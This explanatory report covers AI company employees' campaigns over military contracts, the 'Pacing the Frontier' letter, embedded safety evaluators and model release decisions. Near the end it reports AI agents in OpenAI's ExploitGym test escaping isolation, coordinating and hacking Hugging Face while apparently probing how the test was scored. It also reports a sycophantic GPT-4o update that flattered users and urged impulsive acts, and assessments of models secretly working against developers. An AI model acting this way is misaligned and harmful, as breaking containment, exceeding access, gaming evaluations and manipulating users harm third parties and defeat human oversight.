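In 2021, while Google's weapons pledge was still in force, Google and Amazon agreed to provide Israel's government with cloud computing and AI tools under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. That October, about 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees published an anonymous letter asking their companies to pull out. Google has said that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons. Google's critics say the Israeli military uses the service anyway.

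The campaign grew during the war in Gaza. On 16 April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of its cloud business. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 50 in total within a week, saying they had disrupted work, and it kept the contract.

The demand was as precise as the one over Maven, but almost everything else was less favourable to the staff. Far fewer employees took part openly, and the war divided them as it divided the public. Google stood to lose a large customer rather than a small trial project. Israel had also prepared for this kind of pressure. In 2021 a finance ministry lawyer told reporters that the tender's terms barred the companies from cutting off services because of a boycott.

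The firings did spread word of the contract. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who worked on electricity grids at Google DeepMind in London, first heard of Nimbus because of them, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She later helped organise her colleagues. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed an internal letter asking the company to end its military contracts. TIME, which revealed the letter that August, reported that signatories had received no meaningful response.

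Microsoft's staff got further with a similar complaint. They had been protesting the company's sales to the Israeli military for more than a year when The Guardian reported in August 2025 that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Protesters then occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president, and Microsoft fired several of them. In September, after a review found evidence supporting parts of the report, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services but kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. Smith credited the newspaper, which is believable because little had changed before it published the story, though the staff may have made the story harder to ignore.

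### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the February 2026 dispute, Anthropic's own management had set the limits on how the Pentagon could use its models. Under a contract worth up to $200 million, the company would not allow them to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human control. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" in classified work, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Anthropic objected that its models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons, so it might allow that use later.

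Defense secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using its products. Anthropic refused to give way. The Pentagon cancelled the company's contract and applied the label.

Staff at two rivals, Google and OpenAI, had meanwhile published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to put aside their differences and refuse the same two uses. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They were trying to create the common knowledge that Schulman later hoped the pacing letter would create.

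The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They verified that each signatory worked at Google or OpenAI, and let signatories keep their names private. When the total passed 450, almost 400 signatories were from Google and about half had made their names public, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Outsiders can check the named signatories but have to rely on the organisers' verification for the rest. By 10 March nearly 900 people had signed. Fortune (2026) also describes a court brief in which employees of the two companies, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic's legal challenge.

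OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal. Altman had told his staff that he shared Anthropic's limits, and he said the agreement respected them. The Center for AI Safety says the contract allows autonomous targeting and attack. The two descriptions may be compatible, because OpenAI's published wording bars the AI from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Days later Altman conceded that OpenAI had rushed the deal and added language against domestic surveillance of Americans. Staff had asked for that, but customers were also deleting ChatGPT in protest. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the agreement.

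The Decoder reported that more than 100 AI employees at Google wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, asking for the same two limits. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. In April, Google nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful purpose. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* relays a report that the deal excludes domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google reportedly has no right to veto how the government uses its models. The contract therefore seems to include some form of the staff's two limits, but Google has little means of enforcing them.

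### Why some campaigns won

The size of the contract explains part of the pattern. Google gave up a contract worth $9 million but kept its share of one worth $1.2 billion. In 2019 Microsoft refused its employees' request to abandon a contract worth up to $479 million to supply headsets to the US Army. But contract size cannot explain why Anthropic accepted the loss of a contract worth up to $200 million, and the risk of losing other customers, when it was a much smaller company than Google.

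Staff were also more united in 2018. The first 3,000 people to sign the Maven letter made up about 3.5% of the workforce of Google's parent company. By May 2026, an open letter against Google's classified Pentagon deal had about a thousand signatures (Fortune, 2026), equal to roughly 0.5% of a workforce that had more than doubled. One person Fortune interviewed said that Google had learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. Nervous employees therefore had fewer ways to find out how many colleagues agreed with them.

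The wording of newer contracts may also make it harder for employees to unite. Zhang and colleagues found that most researchers did not object to military logistics. A contract for "any lawful use" covers both logistics and targeting, so an employee who would refuse to build a weapon can convince herself that her model will mostly be used for logistics. Opponents have to argue about what the customer might do with the model, often without being able to see how it is used, because the work is classified.

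Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon even though AI researchers were still scarce in 2026, which might have given them bargaining power. In 2018, a researcher who disliked Maven could find a well-paid job at a company without such a contract. By May 2026, seven AI companies had reached agreements with the Pentagon, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026). Anthropic was not among them, but it could hire only some of the researchers who might want to leave. Executives have less reason to fear resignations if most other employers have made the same decision.

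Management's view seems to matter most. Google's leaders were uneasy about Maven before the letter appeared. In 2017 Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, warned colleagues in an email to avoid any mention of AI when announcing the deal, because the press would seize on weaponised AI. When Hassabis sold DeepMind in 2014, he reportedly got Google to promise not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, but in 2025 he co-signed the explanation for dropping the weapons pledge. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the headset protest in 2019 by saying that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected. A manager who believes this, or who shares the wider objection that elected governments should decide such questions, can reject any petition on those grounds.

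The victories are harder to credit to staff because they came when managers were already doubtful and might have backed out anyway after a few bad headlines. Staff probably did make the difference on Maven. Google defended the contract in March, after the headlines had begun, and gave it up only after thousands of employees had signed a protest letter and some had left. At Anthropic, the company's leaders set the limits, and there is little evidence that employees had to press for them.

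Another weakness of campaigning against one contract at a time is that staff have to start again with each new project. In 2018, two Google employees circulating a letter against a censored search engine for China complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". The AI Principles were supposed to solve this by settling in advance which projects were acceptable, but they did so only for as long as Google's leaders wanted to keep them.

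### The union effort at Google DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in London now want an agreement that Google could not withdraw on its own. Their union drive began in February 2025, after Google removed the weapons pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting. One employee recalled that the company had made "a big deal about the principles" when they joined.

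In May 2026 the organisers asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as their representatives. Only the CWU's members at DeepMind had voted on unionising, 98% of them in favour, although many headlines said that the staff had voted for it. Fortune (2026) reported that employees in general had not voted, so the 98% is weak evidence of what most of the office wanted.

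Besides union recognition, the organisers wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that DeepMind staff around the world were also considering "research strikes", in which they would hold back work likely to improve products such as Gemini.

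On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The talks produced no agreement. A CWU official accused management of handing the talks to personnel staff who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. In October Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, said publicly that they had resigned over the company's military work. Liguori told The Intercept that staff should have gone on strike that year.

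Google did let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices from November, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. The deal gives Prospect access to employees but no power to bargain for them (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a British employer to recognise a union. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that organisers hoped more than half of a 1,200-person office would take part. Steinhorn relied on the union's supporters, so her account may overstate its prospects. At the start of December the ballot had not yet taken place, and Google recognised no union at DeepMind.

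Even a clear win would not give staff a say over military contracts. If the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google has already argued that the choice of contracts and technologies falls outside those subjects, though it could agree to discuss more. An individual right to refuse projects may be the most realistic of the organisers' demands, because Google could grant it without giving up any contracts.

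## The Pacing the Frontier letter and the pledges that followed it

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand AI staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to back an international project to build technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their employers could grant only part of this request.

The signatories' reasoning starts from the leading companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. If the companies succeed, models could improve faster than anyone can understand or control them, and the world might need more time. But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has a way to slow everyone at once. The signatories want governments to build the ability to do that now, before anyone has to decide whether to use it.

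The Pacing the Frontier letter didn't define the tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that some experts have in mind something like nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and can check that the other keeps to them. For AI, this would mean confirming that a rival had slowed down and applying the same rules to every company at once.

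The letter also contains no call to slow down now, no test for when a slowdown should begin, no deadline for the government, and no indication of what the signatories will do if the government ignores them. It does not mention extinction, which many of them privately fear.

Some of the press coverage confused preparing to slow down with slowing down. Gold wrote in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao signed the same text and commented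 that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", but we can't tell from the signatures how many of the people who want preparations agree with him.

### How many staff signed

A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the day of publication has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The largest group was from Anthropic (533), followed by OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). A day later, the total was 1,224, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He noted that one large developer, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX), was missing.

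The AI researcher Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, estimated the share of each company's staff who had signed. He searched the letter's website for each company's name and took employee counts from LinkedIn. By his count, 546 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees had signed (9.8%), compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The share across the three companies was about 4%.

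These are rough estimates. LinkedIn relies on people to describe their own jobs and update their profiles when they leave. Trask also seems to have divided signatories from all of Google, including some in its cloud business, by the staff of DeepMind alone, which would overstate DeepMind's share. But his totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Some of them signed too, but the share was probably higher than 4% among researchers, and thezvi thinks it was much higher among the best-known names.

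Four per cent is close to the 3.5% of the parent company's workforce who initially signed the Maven letter in 2018, but far below the more than 90% of OpenAI's staff who threatened to leave in November 2023. Staff who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, not seen it in time, or preferred not to put their names to anything.

The signatories include people who had been wary of public statements. In 2025, Neel Nanda expected that calling for a halt would annoy his colleagues or go unnoticed, but he signed the letter under his own name, as did his manager, Rohin Shah. Signing was less risky for them than the statement Nanda had refused to make, because the letter's request was milder and Anca Dragan, Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment, had also signed.

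### Staff pressure or company policy

The letter is hard to treat as pressure from below because senior leaders signed it. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; Meta's chief scientist; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter almost immediately.

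OpenAI's leaders may also have influenced the text. The day after the letter came out, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He didn't say which words the company had contributed. Staff may have accepted a weaker draft to get executives' support, or executives may have proposed the idea themselves, which would make the letter closer to a lobbying document with employees' names on it.

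Anthropic had taken a similar position almost eight weeks earlier, on 4 June, when it became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development. The company had commercial reasons to want one, since a rule that slowed every company would hurt it less than slowing down alone. The letter can't have persuaded Anthropic's leaders to take that position, but their staff may have done so earlier in private.

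The objection is weaker for the other two large employers. Meta declined to comment when Gold asked about the letter, and Google didn't immediately respond. About 250 of their employees had signed a public statement that neither company had endorsed, though some senior managers had signed too.

Defenders of the letter can accept all this and still think it mattered, because staff learned from it how many of their colleagues agreed with them. John Schulman mentioned this common knowledge when he signed. A researcher at Google who worried about automated AI research could now look up who else at Google did, and find hundreds of people at rival companies who would probably talk to her. Executives' signatures helped, since they showed nervous employees that signing was safe.

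The leaders' signatures also made the list less informative. Some people may have signed because their boss had, and a reader can't tell them apart from those who would have signed anyway. Nearly a quarter of the early signatories withheld their names, though one might expect almost everybody to give a name if agreeing with the company's leaders carried no risk. Some probably feared hostile strangers more than their managers, but others may have doubted that their managers' support would last.

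In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned, three researchers who had signed the letter took stronger positions in public. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, Julie Steele of OpenAI called on companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he feared AI would kill us all. Having already taken a mild position by signing may have made this easier. But Connor Leahy, who campaigns for AI regulation, told the New York Times that researchers had long been afraid of seeming alarmist, and that he saw the "dam break" only after Coxon's posts. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". Colleagues there didn't need the letter to learn one another's opinions, so people probably learned more from it about opinions at other companies than at their own.

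### What Washington did with the request

In the two months before the letter, by Nolan's account, the US government had restricted frontier models and selectively allowed their release, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full launch of another model. These measures gave the government some control over releases in the United States but did not slow development inside the companies or abroad.

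In late September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, which commits them to independent assessments of their safety controls. The accord is voluntary, covers only American companies, and deals mainly with how they manage risk, whereas the letter's signatories had asked for an international effort and tools to control the speed of AI development. Outside assessors could help with that, because a government can't enforce a limit on AI research unless someone can see how much of that research a company has automated. But the accord doesn't set such a limit or create a way to agree on one.

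It is hard to credit the letter even for this much. Altman was discussing pacing with White House officials at about the same time, and Demis Hassabis had recently proposed an international standards body for new models, with support from Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Officials who wanted to please the industry could have listened to these executives. In the weeks after Coxon resigned, members of Congress from both parties were also demanding investigations and regulation.

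### From Coxon's resignation to Amodei's essay

Coxon was among the Anthropic employees who signed the letter. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he announced on X that he was leaving. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly. He told the New York Times that his decision had been mostly gradual and emotional, until something "snapped".

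Staff then urged their top executives to agree to a pause. Unlike the letter, this would have required their own employers to act at once. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei wrote in a 3,800-word essay that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. He called for international cooperation on the speed of development. He also wanted AI companies to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company and have access to its internal systems, so that these evaluators could report incidents and track safety practices. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that he committed Anthropic to taking the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman soon wrote on X that he agreed and that OpenAI would do the same.

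Staff had asked for a pause. The essay accepted their argument that development was too fast, but its only unconditional commitment was to inspection, which wouldn't slow anything by itself. Reuters later wrote that companies were presenting outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down. Evaluators might still lead to a slowdown if they found something alarming, and rivals who agreed to slow down together would need someone to confirm that they had.

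The timing suggests that Coxon and his former colleagues had some effect. The chief executive had supported pacing since June, and he chose to publish at length that Saturday, after a week in which his staff had talked about little else. But the timing doesn't show whether he was responding to the private appeals or to the public reaction to Coxon. Senator Josh Hawley had announced an investigation of OpenAI that Thursday, and more than 15 states had already opened their own. Under that much scrutiny, he might have promised outside oversight even if his staff had asked for nothing.

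The content of the pledge suggests that it was a response to recent AI incidents more than to employee pressure. Investigators had recently found that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was much larger than the company first reported, and that other agents had escaped its control on several occasions. Alexander Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, complained to NPR that the public had to rely on developers to assess such incidents thoroughly and report them honestly, and that they were doing neither. Embedded evaluators address that complaint more directly than they address employees' concern that the work is going too fast. Coxon himself wrote that warnings such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable.

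The planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI may also help explain why the companies offered outside evaluators rather than a pause. Investors would dislike a long pause much more than a few evaluators, and might even welcome the evaluators if the alternative was another embarrassing incident or a lawsuit. The planned listings don't explain why the companies made the offer that week.

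Staff probably got the companies to make their pledges sooner and in public. There is much weaker evidence that staff decided what the companies pledged, and by September the executives hardly needed persuading that AI was dangerous. Altman was also responding to Amodei's promise. If he had refused to match it, OpenAI would have looked like the less careful company when only OpenAI was under investigation.

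### What Anthropic gave METR

The promise of employee-level access could mean many things, and the companies spent the next month negotiating its terms. On 22 September OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles it wanted them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. METR responded on 14 October with its own proposal, which called for developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose any limits on access.

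Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require them to remove some narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

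The company also encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. An employee who thinks her managers have understated a problem can now tell someone able to publish a conclusion about it, without breaking a rule or leaving the company.

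METR still can't see everything that an employee might, because customer data, legally privileged documents and the models' architecture are off limits. The architecture could be important because it may affect whether people can follow a model's reasoning. Anthropic also chose its evaluator, and METR is so far the only one with the highest of the company's three levels of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest level and needs approval to publish.

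Six people may also be too few. In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argued that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Another consultant, John Strand, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week. Neither had inside knowledge of the arrangement, but Krell's point about the volume of material would apply at any large company.

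Anthropic nevertheless kept most of its promise within five weeks, on terms that didn't allow it to suppress unwelcome conclusions. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in negotiations. It isn't clear whether METR's insistence, press coverage or Anthropic's own staff caused this change.

### What OpenAI gave its four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had chosen Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that makes tools for examining what happens inside AI models). Each of the four has its own task and terms.

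| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months; models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
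| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour? | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | "Deep access", which neither party has defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to this. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

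The limits on conversation may matter most. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before any substantive discussion with others. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the internal Slack where OpenAI employees talk to one another. She thinks staff interviews matter because they show outsiders what they have missed. An OpenAI employee with a concern is therefore in a weaker position than one at Anthropic, because without approval she can't discuss it with Apollo in any depth before OpenAI knows.

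thezvi is pleased that the assessments are happening at all. He considers the partners credible and the questions valuable, and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. But he thinks the terms don't meet Altman's commitment, and that none of the four assessments covers what he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job, which is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation has the final say on much of it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is hardly a neutral observer, but the terms it quotes come from the company and the assessors.

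OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm in writing what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work and had signed the pacing letter, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That fairly describes parts of the programme. Transluce will read the unedited reasoning of at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

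Some safeguards against interference are also stronger than the critics' summaries suggest. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable. Transluce is taking no payment, and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board even where it can't publish them. The board, though not the public, will therefore learn about internal models from someone other than OpenAI's management.

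Short visits limit how much investigators can analyze themselves. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Six weeks or four months is considerably better, but still much less time than an employee would have to learn which questions to ask.

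OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, and thezvi noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge. The four agreements plausibly provide the independent assessments of safety controls that the accord requires, but they fall well short of the employee-like access Altman promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* suggests that political pressure forced the company to act, and California sued OpenAI in the same week. The lawsuit may have made the announcement more urgent, but it can't explain the agreements, because OpenAI had already been negotiating with outside assessors for more than a month.

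Some OpenAI staff had tried to hold the company to the pledge during those negotiations. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers it dismissed in October, recalled watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having such conversations when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access. "Nobody had a good answer", he wrote. Tomek Korbak, another of the three, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He now calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but the terms that Transluce published support their account that the company offered less access than Altman had promised.

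Anthropic, where a much larger share of staff had signed the letter, came closer to doing what it had promised. But two companies are too few to show that signatures made the difference, and Amodei had proposed the evaluators himself, while Altman had agreed to match a rival. Staff influence may be easier to observe in early 2027, when Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a second assessment with broader access. It is due to cover how test results affect decisions to release a model, though the two sides haven't yet settled the details.

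## Whether staff advocacy has changed release decisions

Until Transluce begins its second assessment, outsiders have to rely on leaks, company posts and a few interviews to work out how test results affect OpenAI's launches. Other companies are no easier to study. Such sources often show that staff objected to a launch, but rarely show that the objection changed anything.

Some employees have a formal role in the launch process. They test the model, write the risk assessment or sit on the committee that reviews it. Everyone else has to argue their case from outside it. People with a formal role are probably better placed to influence the decision, since managers have asked for their opinion, but their influence is harder to measure. If a model fails a test and the company's rules forbid a launch, the launch may be delayed without anyone having to argue for it. Advocacy matters more when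 the results are ambiguous, or when managers want to launch despite them.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. It withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

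The employees who favoured this caution were also among those running the project. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy work, his colleague Miles Brundage and Dario Amodei all helped write the announcement. There is no sign that they met much resistance, and the delay did OpenAI little harm because it had no product based on GPT-2. The delay may not have achieved much either. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of donated computing. When OpenAI released the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

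OpenAI had more to lose by delaying GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it the following March, after what it described as six months of safety research, risk assessment and improvement. More than 50 outside experts tested the model for dangerous behaviour. The work also made the product better. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. A company that cared only about sales might have spent some of those months the same way, and there is no public evidence that staff had to press for that time.

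OpenAI also hired forecasters to estimate how the launch would affect competition between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure on rivals to speed up. OpenAI launched the model without this delay and published the prediction in the accompanying report.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases, but during those months Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, described this to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied his account and then confirmed it.

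### Bard

Google gave its reviewers a say over Bard, the chatbot it built to compete with ChatGPT, and then overruled them. Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg reported this in April 2023, using internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. Shortly before the launch, one employee who tested Bard called it a "pathological liar", and another found that its advice on scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death.

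In February, an employee wrote in an internal message group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message. Members of the team that reviewed AI products also submitted a risk assessment concluding that Bard was not ready. Bloomberg reported that their director, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai replied that she had corrected some of their assumptions and added further risks, and that a group of senior leaders had then approved a limited launch.

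Google opened Bard to a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March and called it an experiment. The waiting list and the label may have been small concessions to the reviewers, but Google had another reason to be careful. Its parent company had lost about $100 billion in market value in February after an advertisement showed Bard making a factual error.

This is strong evidence that staff objected and lost, since documents record what they asked for, but it doesn't show that Google's managers were always less cautious than their staff. According to a 2023 account in The Wall Street Journal, the researchers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer spent years pressing Google to release an earlier chatbot. Executives refused, partly on safety grounds, and both men left in 2021 to start their own company. ChatGPT's success seems to have changed how much risk executives would accept,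 and neither the employees who objected to a release nor those who had pushed for one had much influence on that change.

### GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush through a new testing procedure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. One person told the paper, "We basically failed at the process."

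These employees wanted the launch delayed rather than cancelled, but OpenAI did not delay it. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that the team had completed its tests in a single week and that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which began the day after the launch.

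More time for testing might not have changed the decision to release GPT-4o. According to the Journal, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. But in August OpenAI published a "medium" rating for that risk, and its framework at the time allowed the release of models with that rating. Longer tests would still have given OpenAI better information before the launch and a chance to add safeguards.

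The complaint doesn't seem to have slowed later launches. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to test its models, down from months. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, making it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explained how the company had missed the problem.

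OpenAI's usual automated tests of the update had looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small share of users who received the update with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to models before launch, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so they had no score to support their impression. The company launched the update because the test results were good, and later described this as the wrong call.

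An A/B test was a poor way to settle the disagreement. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well in a test of how much they like it. The fault that bothered the testers could therefore have improved the result that persuaded managers to ignore them.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had disliked the update and had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. These employees had a formal role and raised the right problem before the launch, but were overruled. Public embarrassment led OpenAI to begin withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it, as users posted examples of its behaviour online.

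OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality would be reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely. It also promised to give more weight to testers' judgement and to let volunteers try some updates early. Outside critics had dismissed its first explanation, which *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* calls "paper thin". Willison (2025), a software developer, had also found it thin, but compared the fuller version to a good engineering report on a system failure.

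The testers probably influenced these rules. Without their warning, OpenAI could have concluded that it only needed another automated test. Because the testers had noticed something the tests missed, OpenAI also had to explain why it had ignored their warning. The rules matter for 2026 because OpenAI gave deception as one of its reasons for cancelling a model that September.

### The Hugging Face incident and the first training pause

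In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can attack software. The agents broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

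OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Immediately after the incident, it also halted the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided separately when each piece of work could resume. It put barriers between experiments so that breaking into one would not by itself give an agent internet access. On 18 August, a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to the more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

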